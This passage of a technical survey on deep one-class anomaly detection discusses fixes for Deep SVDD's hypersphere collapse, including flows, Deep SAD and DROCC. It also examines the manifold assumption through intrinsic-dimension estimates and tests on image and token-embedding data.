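With a pretrained network, another remedy is to keep the features close to where they started. Gui, Wu and Fan (2021), in *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection*, report that fine-tuning such a network with the Deep SVDD loss shrinks all its features to the centre. They freeze the network and train only a small module on top of it. The module pulls each image towards a weighted average of its nearest normal neighbours instead of a single centre, and a penalty keeps the new features near the pretrained ones.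 Their detector scored 97.0 on CIFAR-10, but a version that only stored the features of the normal data, without training on them, scored 96.6, so nearly all of the performance came from the pretrained network.

*MADCluster* (2025), which presents a method for time series, says two earlier methods solve the collapse problem by updating the centre during training. But the first proposition implies that a movable centre on its own makes collapse easier. One of the two methods also trains an autoencoder jointly with the sphere, which is more likely to prevent collapse because a decoder cannot rebuild different inputs from the same point.

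### Invertible networks

A *normalising flow* is an invertible neural network, so no two inputs can share an output and exact collapse is impossible. A flow could still squeeze all the data into a tiny ball around $c$. To prevent this, flow methods track the *Jacobian determinant*, whose absolute value is the factor by which the network stretches or shrinks volume around a given input. In a volume-preserving flow this factor is 1 everywhere, so the network can change the shape of the region the data occupies but not its volume.

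Abu Zaid and colleagues study *uniformly scaling flows*, whose factor can be any number but is the same for every input. The usual way to train a flow is to choose the weights that make the training data most probable. For these flows, they prove that this amounts to minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\varphi(x_i;W)-c\|^2-\ln|\det J(W)|,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian matrix. This is one-class Deep SVDD with a different regulariser in place of weight decay. Shrinking the data reduces the first term but raises the second. If the flow scales all $D$ dimensions up or down together, the two balance when the mean squared distance is $D/2$, or 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 image. Shrinking the data further increases the loss.

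Uniform scaling also prevents the reversed ranking, because the flow's density estimate always falls as the distance from $c$ grows, although that estimate can still be wrong.

An invertible network needs as many outputs as inputs, so it cannot discard irrelevant detail such as the background of a photograph. Abu Zaid and colleagues tried compressing images with an encoder first, but then the guarantee covers only the information that the encoder keeps. Flows can also fail in the opposite way, when training increases the determinant without limit, so Abu Zaid and colleagues add a penalty for that too.

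The evidence comes from experiments that put uniformly scaling flows into three existing detectors of manufacturing defects. On one benchmark, the average AUROC of the detector CFlow rose from 72.5 to 90.8, and its standard deviation between runs fell from 12.8 to 1.1. FastFlow's average hardly changed, going from 91.3 to 91.0. These experiments compare two kinds of flow and do not include Deep SVDD.

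Maziarka, Śmieja and colleagues (2020), in *OneFlow*, return to the original aim of finding the smallest region that holds, say, 95% of the normal data. They measure volume in the input space, where shrinking the features gains nothing. For a flow with uniform scaling, the volume is

$$w\,V_D\,R^D,$$

where $R$ is the radius that encloses 95% of the outputs, $V_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $D$ dimensions, and $w$ is the factor by which the *inverse* network changes volume. Halving all the outputs halves $R$ but multiplies $w$ by $2^D$, so the volume stays the same. Training depends mainly on examples near the boundary, about 8% of a batch of 256, much as a kernel method depends on its support vectors.

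Maziarka and colleagues report that OneFlow beat Deep SVDD on KDDCUP, a dataset of network connections, with an F1 score of 97.0 against 69.8. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. But Deep SVDD's score differs greatly between papers. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sun and Fan, 2023) lists 99.0 for Deep SVDD on KDDCUP, although both papers list the same 79.5 for the one-class SVM. The 29-point gap between the two Deep SVDD scores is larger than most of the improvements reported for any remedy.

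### Matching a chosen distribution

Xiao and colleagues have a different objection to Deep SVDD, that the learned sphere can be largely empty. The loss pulls normal examples towards the centre but does nothing to spread them evenly around it. In their illustration, Deep SVDD maps medical records of thyroid patients to two dimensions, and the normal records leave much of the circle empty. The detector would accept any anomaly that landed in the gap. A smaller circle would not help, because it would exclude many normal records.

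Even after perfect training, a high-dimensional sphere has empty space around its center $c$. If a uniformly scaling flow fitted the CIFAR-10 images exactly, nearly all the normal outputs would lie between 37 and 41 units from $c$. Yet an input that mapped exactly to $c$ would get the lowest possible anomaly score.

Xiao and colleagues choose in advance how the outputs should be distributed and train an encoder $f$ to match that distribution, along with a decoder $g$. They minimise

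$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(Z,Z_T)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-g(f(x_i))\|^2.$$

Here $Z$ is the set of encoded training examples and $Z_T$ is a random sample from the target distribution. MMD, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, uses a kernel to compare similarities within each set with similarities between the sets, and is close to zero when the distributions match. A collapsed encoder scores poorly on both terms because a single point does not match the target distribution and the decoder cannot rebuild the inputs from it.

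They tested four targets: a Gaussian cut off at a fixed radius, a uniformly filled ball, the shell between two spheres, and the surface of a single sphere. The surface did best in most of the image tests. With that target, an input can be scored by its distance from the surface, so points inside the sphere also count as anomalous. But the outputs matched the targets only roughly, and the average distance to the nearest encoded training examples usually worked better as a score. Computing that average requires storing the encoded training set, which Deep SVDD doesn't have to do.

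Using the surface as the target and the nearest-neighbour score gave an average AUROC of 72.0 on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.8 for Deep SVDD, and 94.7 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 84.8. λ and the number of neighbours were chosen separately for each normal class, which a user without example anomalies could hardly do.

### Adding a few labelled anomalies

Sometimes the developers do have a few anomalies, such as photographs of yield signs that the camera once mistook for stop signs. Deep SAD (deep semi-supervised anomaly detection), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, introduced, extends Deep SVDD to use them. Its training set has $n$ unlabelled examples, most of them presumably normal, and $m$ labelled examples $\tilde x_j$, with $\tilde y_j=+1$ for normal and −1 for anomalous. The objective is

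$$\min_W\;\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^n\|\varphi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^m\left(\|\varphi(\tilde x_j;W)-c\|^2\right)^{\tilde y_j}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W^\ell\|_F^2.$$

The number η sets the weight of the labelled examples. For a labelled anomaly, the exponent −1 turns the squared distance into its inverse. At a distance of 10 from the centre, the anomaly adds 0.01 to the second sum; at 1 it adds 1, and at 0.1 it adds 100. Mapping every input to $c$ would now make that sum extremely large.

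Ruff and colleagues tried simpler penalties before the inverse distance. Subtracting the squared distance made training diverge, because the network could lower the loss without limit by pushing anomalies further from the centre. The inverse distance avoids this because it can never fall below zero. A hinge loss, which penalises anomalies only when they are closer than some margin, was hard to optimise and performed worse.

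They also interpret the method in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance σ² in each of $d$ dimensions, their entropy is

$$\frac d2\left(1+\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)\right).$$

Deep SVDD reduces the variance of the normal outputs and therefore their entropy. Deep SAD does the same but also raises the entropy of the outputs for anomalies. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it doesn't require anomalies to resemble one another, so yield signs and billboards can land on opposite sides of the sphere.

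Ruff and colleagues tested whether Deep SAD catches unfamiliar anomalies by training it with labelled anomalies from only one of the nine anomalous classes and testing it on all nine. Deep SAD did best on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary classifier did poorly on the new classes when it had few labels. Performance fell as they mixed more anomalies into the unlabelled examples, and rose when the labelled anomalies came from more classes. Changing η between 0.01 and 100 made little difference.

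Chong and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 give a rough measure of the benefit. Their Deep SVDD averaged 67.9 without labelled anomalies, and the Deep SAD objective averaged 80.9 with about 500 anomalies from a single class. That class makes up only a ninth of the test anomalies, so even detecting it perfectly would have raised the average by just 3.6 points. Most of the improvement must have come from better detection of anomaly classes absent from training. But those classes were also photographs from the same dataset and may have had much in common with the known class.

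When the anomalies came from several classes, Deep SAD scored lower in *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) than Ruff and colleagues had reported. It was still the best method on handwritten digits, but the study's own method beat it on CIFAR-10 when anomalies were more common.

A trained Deep SAD detector has the same form as a trained Deep SVDD detector, a fixed network and a centre, so tools for one often work for the other. For example, *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) calculates p-values for the anomalies that Deep SVDD flags, and the same method applies to Deep SAD. The method assumes Gaussian data and a piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network.

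Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, return to the hinge loss but let training choose the margin. They use two spheres with the same centre. Normal examples should lie inside the smaller one, of radius $R$, and known anomalies outside the larger one, of radius $\sqrt{R^2+\rho^2}$. With $n$ normal examples, $m$ anomalies and $d_i$ for an example's distance from the centre, the objective without weight decay is

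$$R^2-\nu\rho^2+\frac{1}{\nu_1 n}\sum_{\text{normal}}\max\{0,\;d_i^2-R^2\}+\frac{1}{\nu_2 m}\sum_{\text{anomalies}}\max\{0,\;R^2+\rho^2-d_i^2\}.$$

Training lowers the objective by shrinking the inner sphere and widening the gap. The objective is at least 0 if the network maps every input to the centre, but it can be negative if the network separates the two groups. Ruff and colleagues had ruled out moving the centre $c$ during training, but Yang and colleagues allow it. They require $c$ to have length 1, so it cannot shrink to the origin, and they express both $c$ and $R$ through the weights of the network's last layer.

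This method averaged 83.4 on CIFAR-10, against 64.8 for Deep SVDD, but its training data included far more information. Yang and colleagues trained it on 10% of the anomalies, drawn from all nine anomalous classes. On CIFAR-10, that means 4,500 anomalies alongside 5,000 normal training images, which is close to ordinary two-class classification and leaves no unfamiliar class in the test. Their comparison also includes no other deep method trained on labelled anomalies, such as Deep SAD, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the margin and how much from the anomalies.

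## What the manifold assumption requires

A detector trained without anomalies can catch them only if they lie where normal data don't. The manifold assumption is that normal data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface and anomalies lie off it. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes the version behind much of machine learning, in which most of the input space consists of invalid inputs and the interesting inputs lie on a collection of such surfaces. For instance, a grid of randomly coloured pixels almost never looks like a photograph.

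### A curve in the plane

A *manifold* is a smooth curve, a smooth surface, or the equivalent in more dimensions. Every point on a circle of radius 1 in the plane has two coordinates, but the angle alone is enough to locate it, so the circle's *intrinsic dimension* is 1. Its *ambient dimension* is 2, the dimension of the plane that contains it. The circle is a manifold because any short enough piece of it is almost straight. A figure eight is not a manifold, because even the smallest piece around its crossing point is a cross.

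At the point (1, 0) the circle runs vertically, so its *tangent direction* there is vertical and its *normal direction* is horizontal. ("Normal" here means perpendicular to the curve and is unrelated to normal data.) A step of 0.1 in the normal direction ends 0.1 away from the circle, while the same step in the tangent direction ends at (1, 0.1), only 0.005 away. On a manifold of dimension $d$ in a space of $D$ dimensions, every point has $d$ tangent directions and $D-d$ normal ones.

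Moving the stop-sign camera around the sign or waiting for dusk changes the photograph in directions tangent to the manifold, because the result is still a photograph of a stop sign. Adding random specks moves the photograph mostly perpendicular to the manifold. All real photographs contain some noise of this kind, so normal data lie near the manifold at best.

How sharply the surface bends also matters. The *curvature* of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, so small circles bend more. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) uses a related quantity, the *reach*, which is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A hairpin whose straight arms run 0.2 apart has a reach of at most 0.1, because a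 point midway between the arms is equally close to both.

### Five conditions

For a one-class detector, the assumption comes down to five conditions, and a different error follows when each one fails.

| Condition | Error if it fails |
|---|---|
| Normal data have low intrinsic dimension. | No realistic training set covers the surface, so the detector rejects many new normal inputs or accepts far too large a region. |
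| Training examples are dense relative to the surface's curvature. | The detector misplaces the surface between examples. It rejects normal inputs on a bend and accepts anomalies that cut the corner. |
| Anomalies lie farther off the surface than the gaps between examples. | No threshold separates anomalies from unfamiliar normal inputs. |
| The learned map keeps off-manifold directions visible. | Some anomalies get the same output as normal data and pass at any useful threshold. |
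| The distance used is meaningful. | Harmless variation can score higher than a real anomaly, which may reverse the ranking. |

More training data can narrow the gaps between examples, but it does not fix a map that discards the directions needed to distinguish outliers from normal data. It also does little to fix a distance that doesn't reflect how far an input is from the manifold.

### How many dimensions images have

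Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. Doubling the radius of a ball doubles the number of examples inside it if they lie along a curve, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. In $d$ dimensions the number grows by a factor of $2^d$. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used an estimator based on this idea,

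$$\hat d_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1},$$

where $T_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3, as they might be along a curve. The estimate with $k=3$ is then 1.33. On a surface the distances might be 1, 1.41 and 1.73, which gives 2.66. Three neighbours make for a rough estimate, and both values are too high, but the second is twice the first, as it should be.

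Pope and colleagues averaged the inverses of these estimates over all images in a dataset, inverted the result, and repeated this for values of $k$ from 3 to 20.

| Dataset | Values per image | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

The dimension estimator was tested on artificial images from BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into an image. When all but 10 of the numbers were fixed at zero, the set of possible images had at most 10 dimensions, and the estimates settled around 10.

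*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar check with less reassuring results. It used a version of BigGAN that generates each picture from 120 numbers. When all 120 could vary, the estimated dimension of golden retriever pictures was only 22, and when just one could vary, it was 3. The true dimension in the first case may be below 120, since some of the numbers may hardly affect the picture. But this kind of estimator tends to underestimate high dimensions, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) found that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

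Noise tends to raise estimates of intrinsic dimension. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) tested eight estimators on 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere, and all eight estimates tended to rise with added Gaussian noise. The estimators also disagree on real images. Their estimates ran from 3.49 to 25.71 for a set of face pictures that vary in three known ways, and from 7.92 to 84.66 for the digit 1 in MNIST. Even the highest MNIST estimate is only about a ninth of the number of pixels. The evidence that images have far fewer dimensions than pixels is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

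A dataset may not have a single correct dimension. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle physics paper, explains that the estimate depends on the length scale. At a large enough scale, any dataset looks like a single point, with dimension zero. At smaller scales the shape of the surface appears, and at still smaller scales noise appears and raises the dimension again. For a detector, the relevant scale is the distance at which its anomalies lie.

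Estimates of intrinsic dimension are even harder to interpret when they are made inside a neural network. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of its inputs if it stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, and nearly all common layers meet this requirement. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of image and language models, so this rise cannot reflect an increase in the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over directions. A low estimate for Deep SVDD's 128 outputs would therefore be weak evidence that the network had learned the surface of normal data.

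### Whether normal data form a manifold

The formula above returns a number for any set of points, even if they lie on no smooth surface. Fefferman and colleagues designed an algorithm to test whether data lie near such a surface, or manifold. The user specifies its dimension, maximum volume and minimum reach, and a tolerance for the mean squared distance between the data and the manifold. With high probability, the algorithm correctly reports either that a manifold roughly fitting this description exists or that none meets a somewhat stricter description. In some cases both are true, and either answer is correct.

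"Roughly" and "somewhat" stand for a constant that depends on the dimension. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, point out that Fefferman and colleagues don't give the values of key constants, so the test can't be used in practice. It matters in theory because it shows that a finite sample can settle the question in this approximate form.

*Manifold Hypothesis* (Choi, 2026) describes a procedure that uses noisy measurements to propose a smooth surface and certify an upper limit on how far the surface and the set of possible noise-free inputs lie from each other. The user sets the largest acceptable probability of certifying a limit that is too low. Even a correct limit doesn't show that the inputs form a manifold, because a set with branches or sharp edges can also lie close to a smooth surface.

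Choi's certificate assumes that every part of the normal data is common enough to appear in the sample, which cannot be verified from the data. A rare stop sign design, for example, might never appear. Without this assumption, Choi certifies only that *most* normal inputs lie near the surface. That would still be useful for a detector that rejects inputs beyond a certain distance from the surface, because it limits the rate of false alarms, though it doesn't limit misses.

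### One surface or several

Normal data may also lie on several separate surfaces. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) adopted this view for empirical data in general, and Brown and colleagues tested it on images. They reason that one handwritten 2 can change smoothly into any other 2, but a 2 changing into an 8 passes through shapes that are neither. They also expect an 8 to take more numbers to describe than a 1, whereas a single manifold, as they define it, has the same dimension everywhere.

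Brown and colleagues tested for separate pieces by using a limitation of image generators. A generator that continuously transforms random noise from one connected region cannot produce two separate groups of images without also covering some of the gap between them. So if the classes are separate, one generator per class should do better than a single generator for all of them. They trained both kinds with the same total computation, and added a control in which they split the images at random. The FID scores below measure how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

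| Dataset | One generator | One per class | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Three of the five datasets clearly fit the prediction. On SVHN the differences were within the margin of error, and the random split did best. On CIFAR-100 separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to too few images in each class. But generators trained on random groups of the same size would have had the same problem, and they scored about as well as the single generator. On every dataset except SVHN, estimated dimensions also varied widely between classes, and more than they did between random subsamples of one class.

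Suppose the stop-sign camera has to work in both Germany, where stop signs are octagonal, and Japan, where they are triangular. No series of real signs leads from the octagon to the triangle, so the shapes in between are anomalies. Deep SVDD has one centre and must map both designs close to it. A continuous network can do this and still map the in-between shapes far away. The limitation that Brown and colleagues describe doesn't rule this out, because it applies to generators, which map in the opposite direction. But the Deep SVDD loss is just as low if the network maps the in-between shapes to the centre too.

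### Language-model tokens

The most direct evidence against the assumption comes from language models. These models split text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and represent each one by a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Robinson and colleagues tested whether a model's embeddings lie on a manifold. If they do, the number of tokens within a radius $r$ of any token should grow as a fixed power of $r$, for $r$ below the reach. On logarithmic axes, this growth is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension. A statistically significant change of slope counts against the hypothesis at that token.

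The test rejected the hypothesis at 68 of GPT2's 50,257 tokens, 33 tokens in Llemma7B, 40 in Mistral7B and 54 in Pythia6.9B. That is only about one token in 740 to 970, but a surface has to be smooth everywhere to be a manifold, and failing to reject the hypothesis at a token doesn't show that the surface is smooth there. The estimated dimension also varied widely between tokens. At small radii, it was 20 or less for a quarter of GPT2's tokens and 531 or more for another quarter.

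Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a manifold with very sharp bends could produce the same rejections, and they had to judge the reach by inspecting graphs for a random sample of tokens. Schulte and Rügamer also note that any finite set of points, such as a vocabulary, has an intrinsic dimension of exactly zero. Given these limits, the test can show that a gently curved surface of constant dimension describes these embeddings badly at the distances that separate tokens. A text detector that measured distance in this space would have trouble with a single threshold, because a distance that is ordinary around one token may be extreme around another.

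### Gaps between examples

Even if normal data lie on a smooth surface, the detector has only scattered points from it. Suppose the surface is a $k$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the detector needs an example in every cell of width 0.1. It then needs at least $10^k$ examples. With 13 dimensions, the lowest of the estimates for CIFAR-10, that is ten trillion examples. Even with cells of width 0.5, it would need $2^{13}=8{,}192$, more than the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class.

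Fefferman and colleagues' upper bound on the sample size for fitting a manifold depends on the manifold's dimension $d$, volume $V$ and reach $\tau$, but not on the ambient dimension. The bound contains the term $V/\tau^d$, so halving the reach multiplies this term by $2^d$. Pope and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained classifiers to tell two dog breeds apart in BigGAN images. Images with higher intrinsic dimension required more training examples, whereas enlarging the images made almost no difference.

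Detectors for photographs therefore cannot rely on covering the surface with examples. The network has to generalize across very large gaps between training examples, and how well it does so depends on how the factors behind the images combine. Ten factors with ten levels each give ten billion combinations but only 100 individual levels. If a network could learn the effect of dusk from one viewing angle and apply it at every other angle, it might need hundreds of photographs rather than billions. Low intrinsic dimension alone does not guarantee this kind of transfer, which is a further assumption about the data and the network.

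The gaps matter more where the surface bends. On a circle of radius 1, a straight line between two examples 0.1 apart strays at most 0.00125 from the circle, while a line between examples 1 apart strays by up to 0.13. A detector that filled the wider gap with a straight line would reject normal inputs on the arc and accept anomalies on the line. The effect of a gap depends on its size relative to the radius of the bend. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux varied the radius of their sphere from 0.01 to 100 while keeping 1,000 examples, the estimates of its dimension hardly changed, because the gaps grew along with the sphere. DROCC, a detector that trains on generated anomalies, explicitly assumes that the surface is well sampled and nearly flat in small regions.

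Noise makes it harder to choose a neighbourhood size. Averaging over a large neighbourhood reduces the noise, but the surface is nearly flat only within a small one. If there are few examples and the surface bends sharply, any neighbourhood large enough to reduce the noise sufficiently may be too large for the surface within it to be nearly flat.

### How far off the surface anomalies lie

The gaps between examples also limit which anomalies a detector can catch. Suppose a detector has 12 evenly spaced examples on the circle of radius 1, including one at (1, 0), and scores each input by its distance to the nearest example. A normal input halfway between two examples is 0.26 from both, so the threshold must be above 0.26 to avoid false alarms. But then the detector accepts the point (1.25, 0), which is off the circle but only 0.25 from the nearest example. With 120 examples, the threshold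 can be as low as 0.027, and the detector rejects that point.

When photographs are compared pixel by pixel, an anomaly is often closer to a normal image than neighbouring normal images are to each other. Ruff and colleagues distinguish *sensory* anomalies, such as a cut in the weave of a carpet, from *semantic* ones, such as a dog among cats. A sensory anomaly changes the texture itself and may stand out if the normal data are otherwise uniform. A semantic anomaly can be an ordinary photograph that differs only in its subject, and it may even share a background with the normal images. On CIFAR-10, Ascárate and colleagues found that 76% of nearest neighbours came from a different class. Neighbours picked at random would give about 90%, so closeness was a fairly weak indicator of an image's subject.

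### Which directions the learned map keeps

A learned map can make anomalies stand out by discarding the ways in which normal data vary. A linear illustration, much simpler than any real network, shows how this works and where it fails. Suppose the normal data lie close to the line $y=x$ and are centred on the origin. The map has a single output, $\varphi(x,y)=ax+by$, and its weights must have unit length, so $a^2+b^2=1$. A point $(t,t)$ on the line maps to $(a+b)t$. The spread of the outputs is therefore smallest when $b=-a$, which gives

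$$\varphi(x,y)=\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}.$$

This map discards position along the line (the tangent direction) and keeps distance from it (the normal direction). With the squared output as the anomaly score, the point (1, 0) scores 0.5 and every point on the line scores 0. The detector therefore accepts (3, 3) even if all the training examples lie between (−1, −1) and (1, 1). In that case, (3, 3) is four times as far as (1, 0) from the nearest place where normal data occur.

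Without the unit-length requirement, training could always reduce the spread further by shrinking $a$ and $b$, because real data scatter a little around the line. Both would end at zero and every input would score 0, which is the linear counterpart of hypersphere collapse.

A line in the plane has only one perpendicular direction for the map to preserve. In three dimensions a line has two independent perpendicular directions, and a map with one output must lose some combination of them. If the normal data lie along the $x$-axis and the map is $\varphi(x,y,z)=y$, the point (0, 0, 5) scores 0 even though it is 5 units from the axis.

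The shortage is much worse for images. Deep SVDD's network for CIFAR-10 maps 3,072 input values to 128 outputs. If normal images formed a 26-dimensional surface, there would be 3,046 independent directions perpendicular to it at each image. Near any given image, a ReLU network acts as a linear map, so its 128 outputs can respond to at most 128 independent directions. Small steps in at least 2,918 of the perpendicular directions would therefore leave the output unchanged. A big defect may still change the output, because larger steps reach regions where the network acts as a different linear map.

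Ruff and colleagues warn that the compression in deep feature maps can create such "blind spots". An attacker could look for them, although whether attacks actually leave the manifold is a separate question. A map that neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than fixed factors would have no blind spots, but Schulte and Rügamer note that most networks are not guaranteed to have this property.

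### Whether the distance means anything

Everything so far assumes that a larger distance means a more important difference, which is often false for pixel distance. Suppose a 32 × 32 RGB picture has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving the stripes sideways by one pixel changes all 3,072 values by 1. The L2 distance is then √3072 ≈ 55.4, the largest possible between two such images, even though the two pictures look the same to a person. Changing a single black pixel to white gives a distance of only 1.73, although that pixel might be the defect an inspector is looking for.

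High dimension also makes distances less informative because the nearest and farthest points are almost equally far away. If two images each consist of 3,072 independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the distance between them averages 22.6 with a standard deviation of 0.24, or about 1%. With 26 values, the average is about 2 and the standard deviation is still 0.24, or about 12%. Low intrinsic dimension therefore helps here too, provided that the thousands of remaining directions contain little noise.

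A straight line between two points can also cut across a curved surface instead of following it. The two arms of the hairpin are 0.2 apart in the plane, but a path along the curve from the tip of one arm to the tip of the other may be many times longer. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux note that points that look close in the ambient space can be far apart along the manifold. Distances along the surface can also be unreliable if the surface is irregular. Robinson and colleagues warn that, for token embeddings, these distances may be unstable and may not match differences in meaning.

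Gui and colleagues' results with stored features suggest that a network pretrained on many kinds of image can supply a better distance. Their network had already learned to tell many kinds of object apart during pretraining, whereas pulling cat photographs towards a single point doesn't teach a network how cats differ from dogs.

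## DROCC: training against generated off-manifold points

Deep SVDD trains without anomalies, so its loss does not train the network to keep features that would distinguish them from normal examples. In *DROCC*, Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) generate anomalies during training. Their method, deep robust one-class classification, moves each normal example a set distance through the input space and trains a network to tell the originals from the moved copies.

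This works only if the moved copies are anomalous. Goyal and colleagues assume that normal data lie on a low-dimensional surface that is nearly flat in small regions, and that the training examples cover it densely. Under these assumptions, most points outside a small radius around a training example are off the surface, and the method labels them as anomalies.

### The loss and the shell

The network gives each input a single number, $f_\theta(x)$, which is higher for inputs that look normal, so $-f_\theta(x)$ can serve as the anomaly score. Training solves

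$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\|\theta\|^2+\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i),1)+\mu\max_{\tilde x_i\in N_i(r)}\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),-1)\Big].$$

Here ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier, $\ln(1+e^{-f})$ for the label 1 (normal) and $\ln(1+e^{f})$ for the label −1 (anomalous). The first term is weight decay, and μ sets the weight of the generated anomalies, or *negatives*. They must come from the region

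$$N_i(r)=\{\tilde x:\ \|\tilde x-x_i\|\le\gamma r\ \text{ and }\ \|\tilde x-x_j\|\ge r\ \text{ for every } j\}.$$

A negative is therefore at least $r$ from every training example and at most $\gamma r$ from the example it was generated around. Goyal and colleagues typically set $\gamma$ to 2. The maximum in the loss selects the hardest negative, which is the point in the region that the network most confidently classifies as normal.

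Checking the distance to every training example is slow, so the algorithm checks only the distance to $x_i$. The region becomes a shell around $x_i$, which can contain normal data. In the earlier example, normal inputs had $u=1$ and $v$ between −1 and 1. With $r=0.5$ and γ = 2, the shell around (1, 1) includes the anomaly (1, 1.8) but also the normal point (1, 0.2). The full definition would exclude (1, 0.2) if the training examples were dense, because some of them would lie close to it.

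Goyal and colleagues report that in practice the search does not land on normal points. High dimension makes this less likely to happen by chance. If normal images formed a 26-dimensional surface among 3,072 dimensions, a step in a random direction would have only about 9% of its length along the surface. But the search moves toward points that the network classifies as normal, and the better the network is, the more of those points lie along the surface. Goyal and colleagues say they give the negatives a lower weight as a precaution, although μ is 1 for four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which weights negatives and real examples equally.

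### Searching for hard negatives

The search is a form of projected gradient descent that pushes up the negative's loss. It starts from $x_i$ plus Gaussian noise, and each step has a fixed length and makes the point look more normal to the network. If a step ends at $z$, at distance β from $x_i$, the projection back into the shell is

$$\tilde x_i=x_i+\alpha(z-x_i),\qquad \alpha=\begin{cases}r/\beta & \text{if }\beta<r,\\ \gamma r/\beta & \text{if }\beta>\gamma r,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

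With $r = 2$ and $\gamma = 2$, a point 1 unit from the example moves out to 2, a point 5 units away comes in to 4, and a point 3 units away stays where it is. After several such steps, the algorithm updates the weights to lower the loss on both the originals and the negatives. Training thus alternates between raising and lowering the same loss, and *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) points out that this may make it unstable.

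DROCC's loss discourages hypersphere collapse, because a network that gives every input the same output cannot separate originals from negatives. With μ = 1, the best constant output is 0, which gives a loss of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 per example, while a network that separates the two groups well can bring the loss close to zero. In Deep SVDD, the collapsed network has the lowest possible loss.

The negatives also penalise some of the partial failures that Deep SVDD allows. For example, a network that ignores $v$ cannot both accept (1, 1) and reject (1, 1.8). But the loss applies only to the training examples and their shells, so the network's treatment of (1, 50), far outside every shell, depends on how it extrapolates.

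### Results on curves and photographs

Goyal and colleagues first trained detectors on points from a sine wave in the plane and tested them on copies of the wave shifted up and down. At a shift of 0.2, DROCC had an AUROC of 96.8, against 65.9 for Deep SVDD and 57.0 for the one-class SVM, both of which fitted a loose boundary around the whole wave. At a shift of 1, DROCC scored 100, Deep SVDD 90.5 and the one-class SVM 88.2. But distance to the nearest training example scored 100 at every shift, so densely sampled, noise-free data in two dimensions do not require a neural network.

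Photographs are a harder test. The table gives the one-versus-rest AUROC on CIFAR-10 and the radius used for each class. "Random negatives" is a version of DROCC that picks points in the shell at random instead of searching for hard ones.

| Normal class | Deep SVDD | Nearest neighbour | DROCC | Random negatives | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 61.7 | 69.0 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 8 |
| Automobile | 65.9 | 44.2 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 8 |
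| Bird | 50.8 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 40 |
| Cat | 59.1 | 51.3 | 67.1 | 67.3 | 28 |
| Deer | 60.9 | 76.7 | 73.6 | 56.1 | 32 |
| Dog | 65.7 | 50.0 | 74.4 | 65.9 | 24 |
| Frog | 67.7 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 36 |
| Horse | 67.3 | 51.1 | 71.4 | 62.1 | 32 |
| Ship | 75.9 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 28 |
| Truck | 73.1 | 43.3 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 16 |
| Average | 64.8 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 69.3 | |

DROCC beat Deep SVDD on every class, including by 20 points on airplanes. Nearest neighbours beat DROCC on birds and deer but did worse than chance on automobiles and trucks. Random negatives account for nearly half of DROCC's average gain over Deep SVDD.

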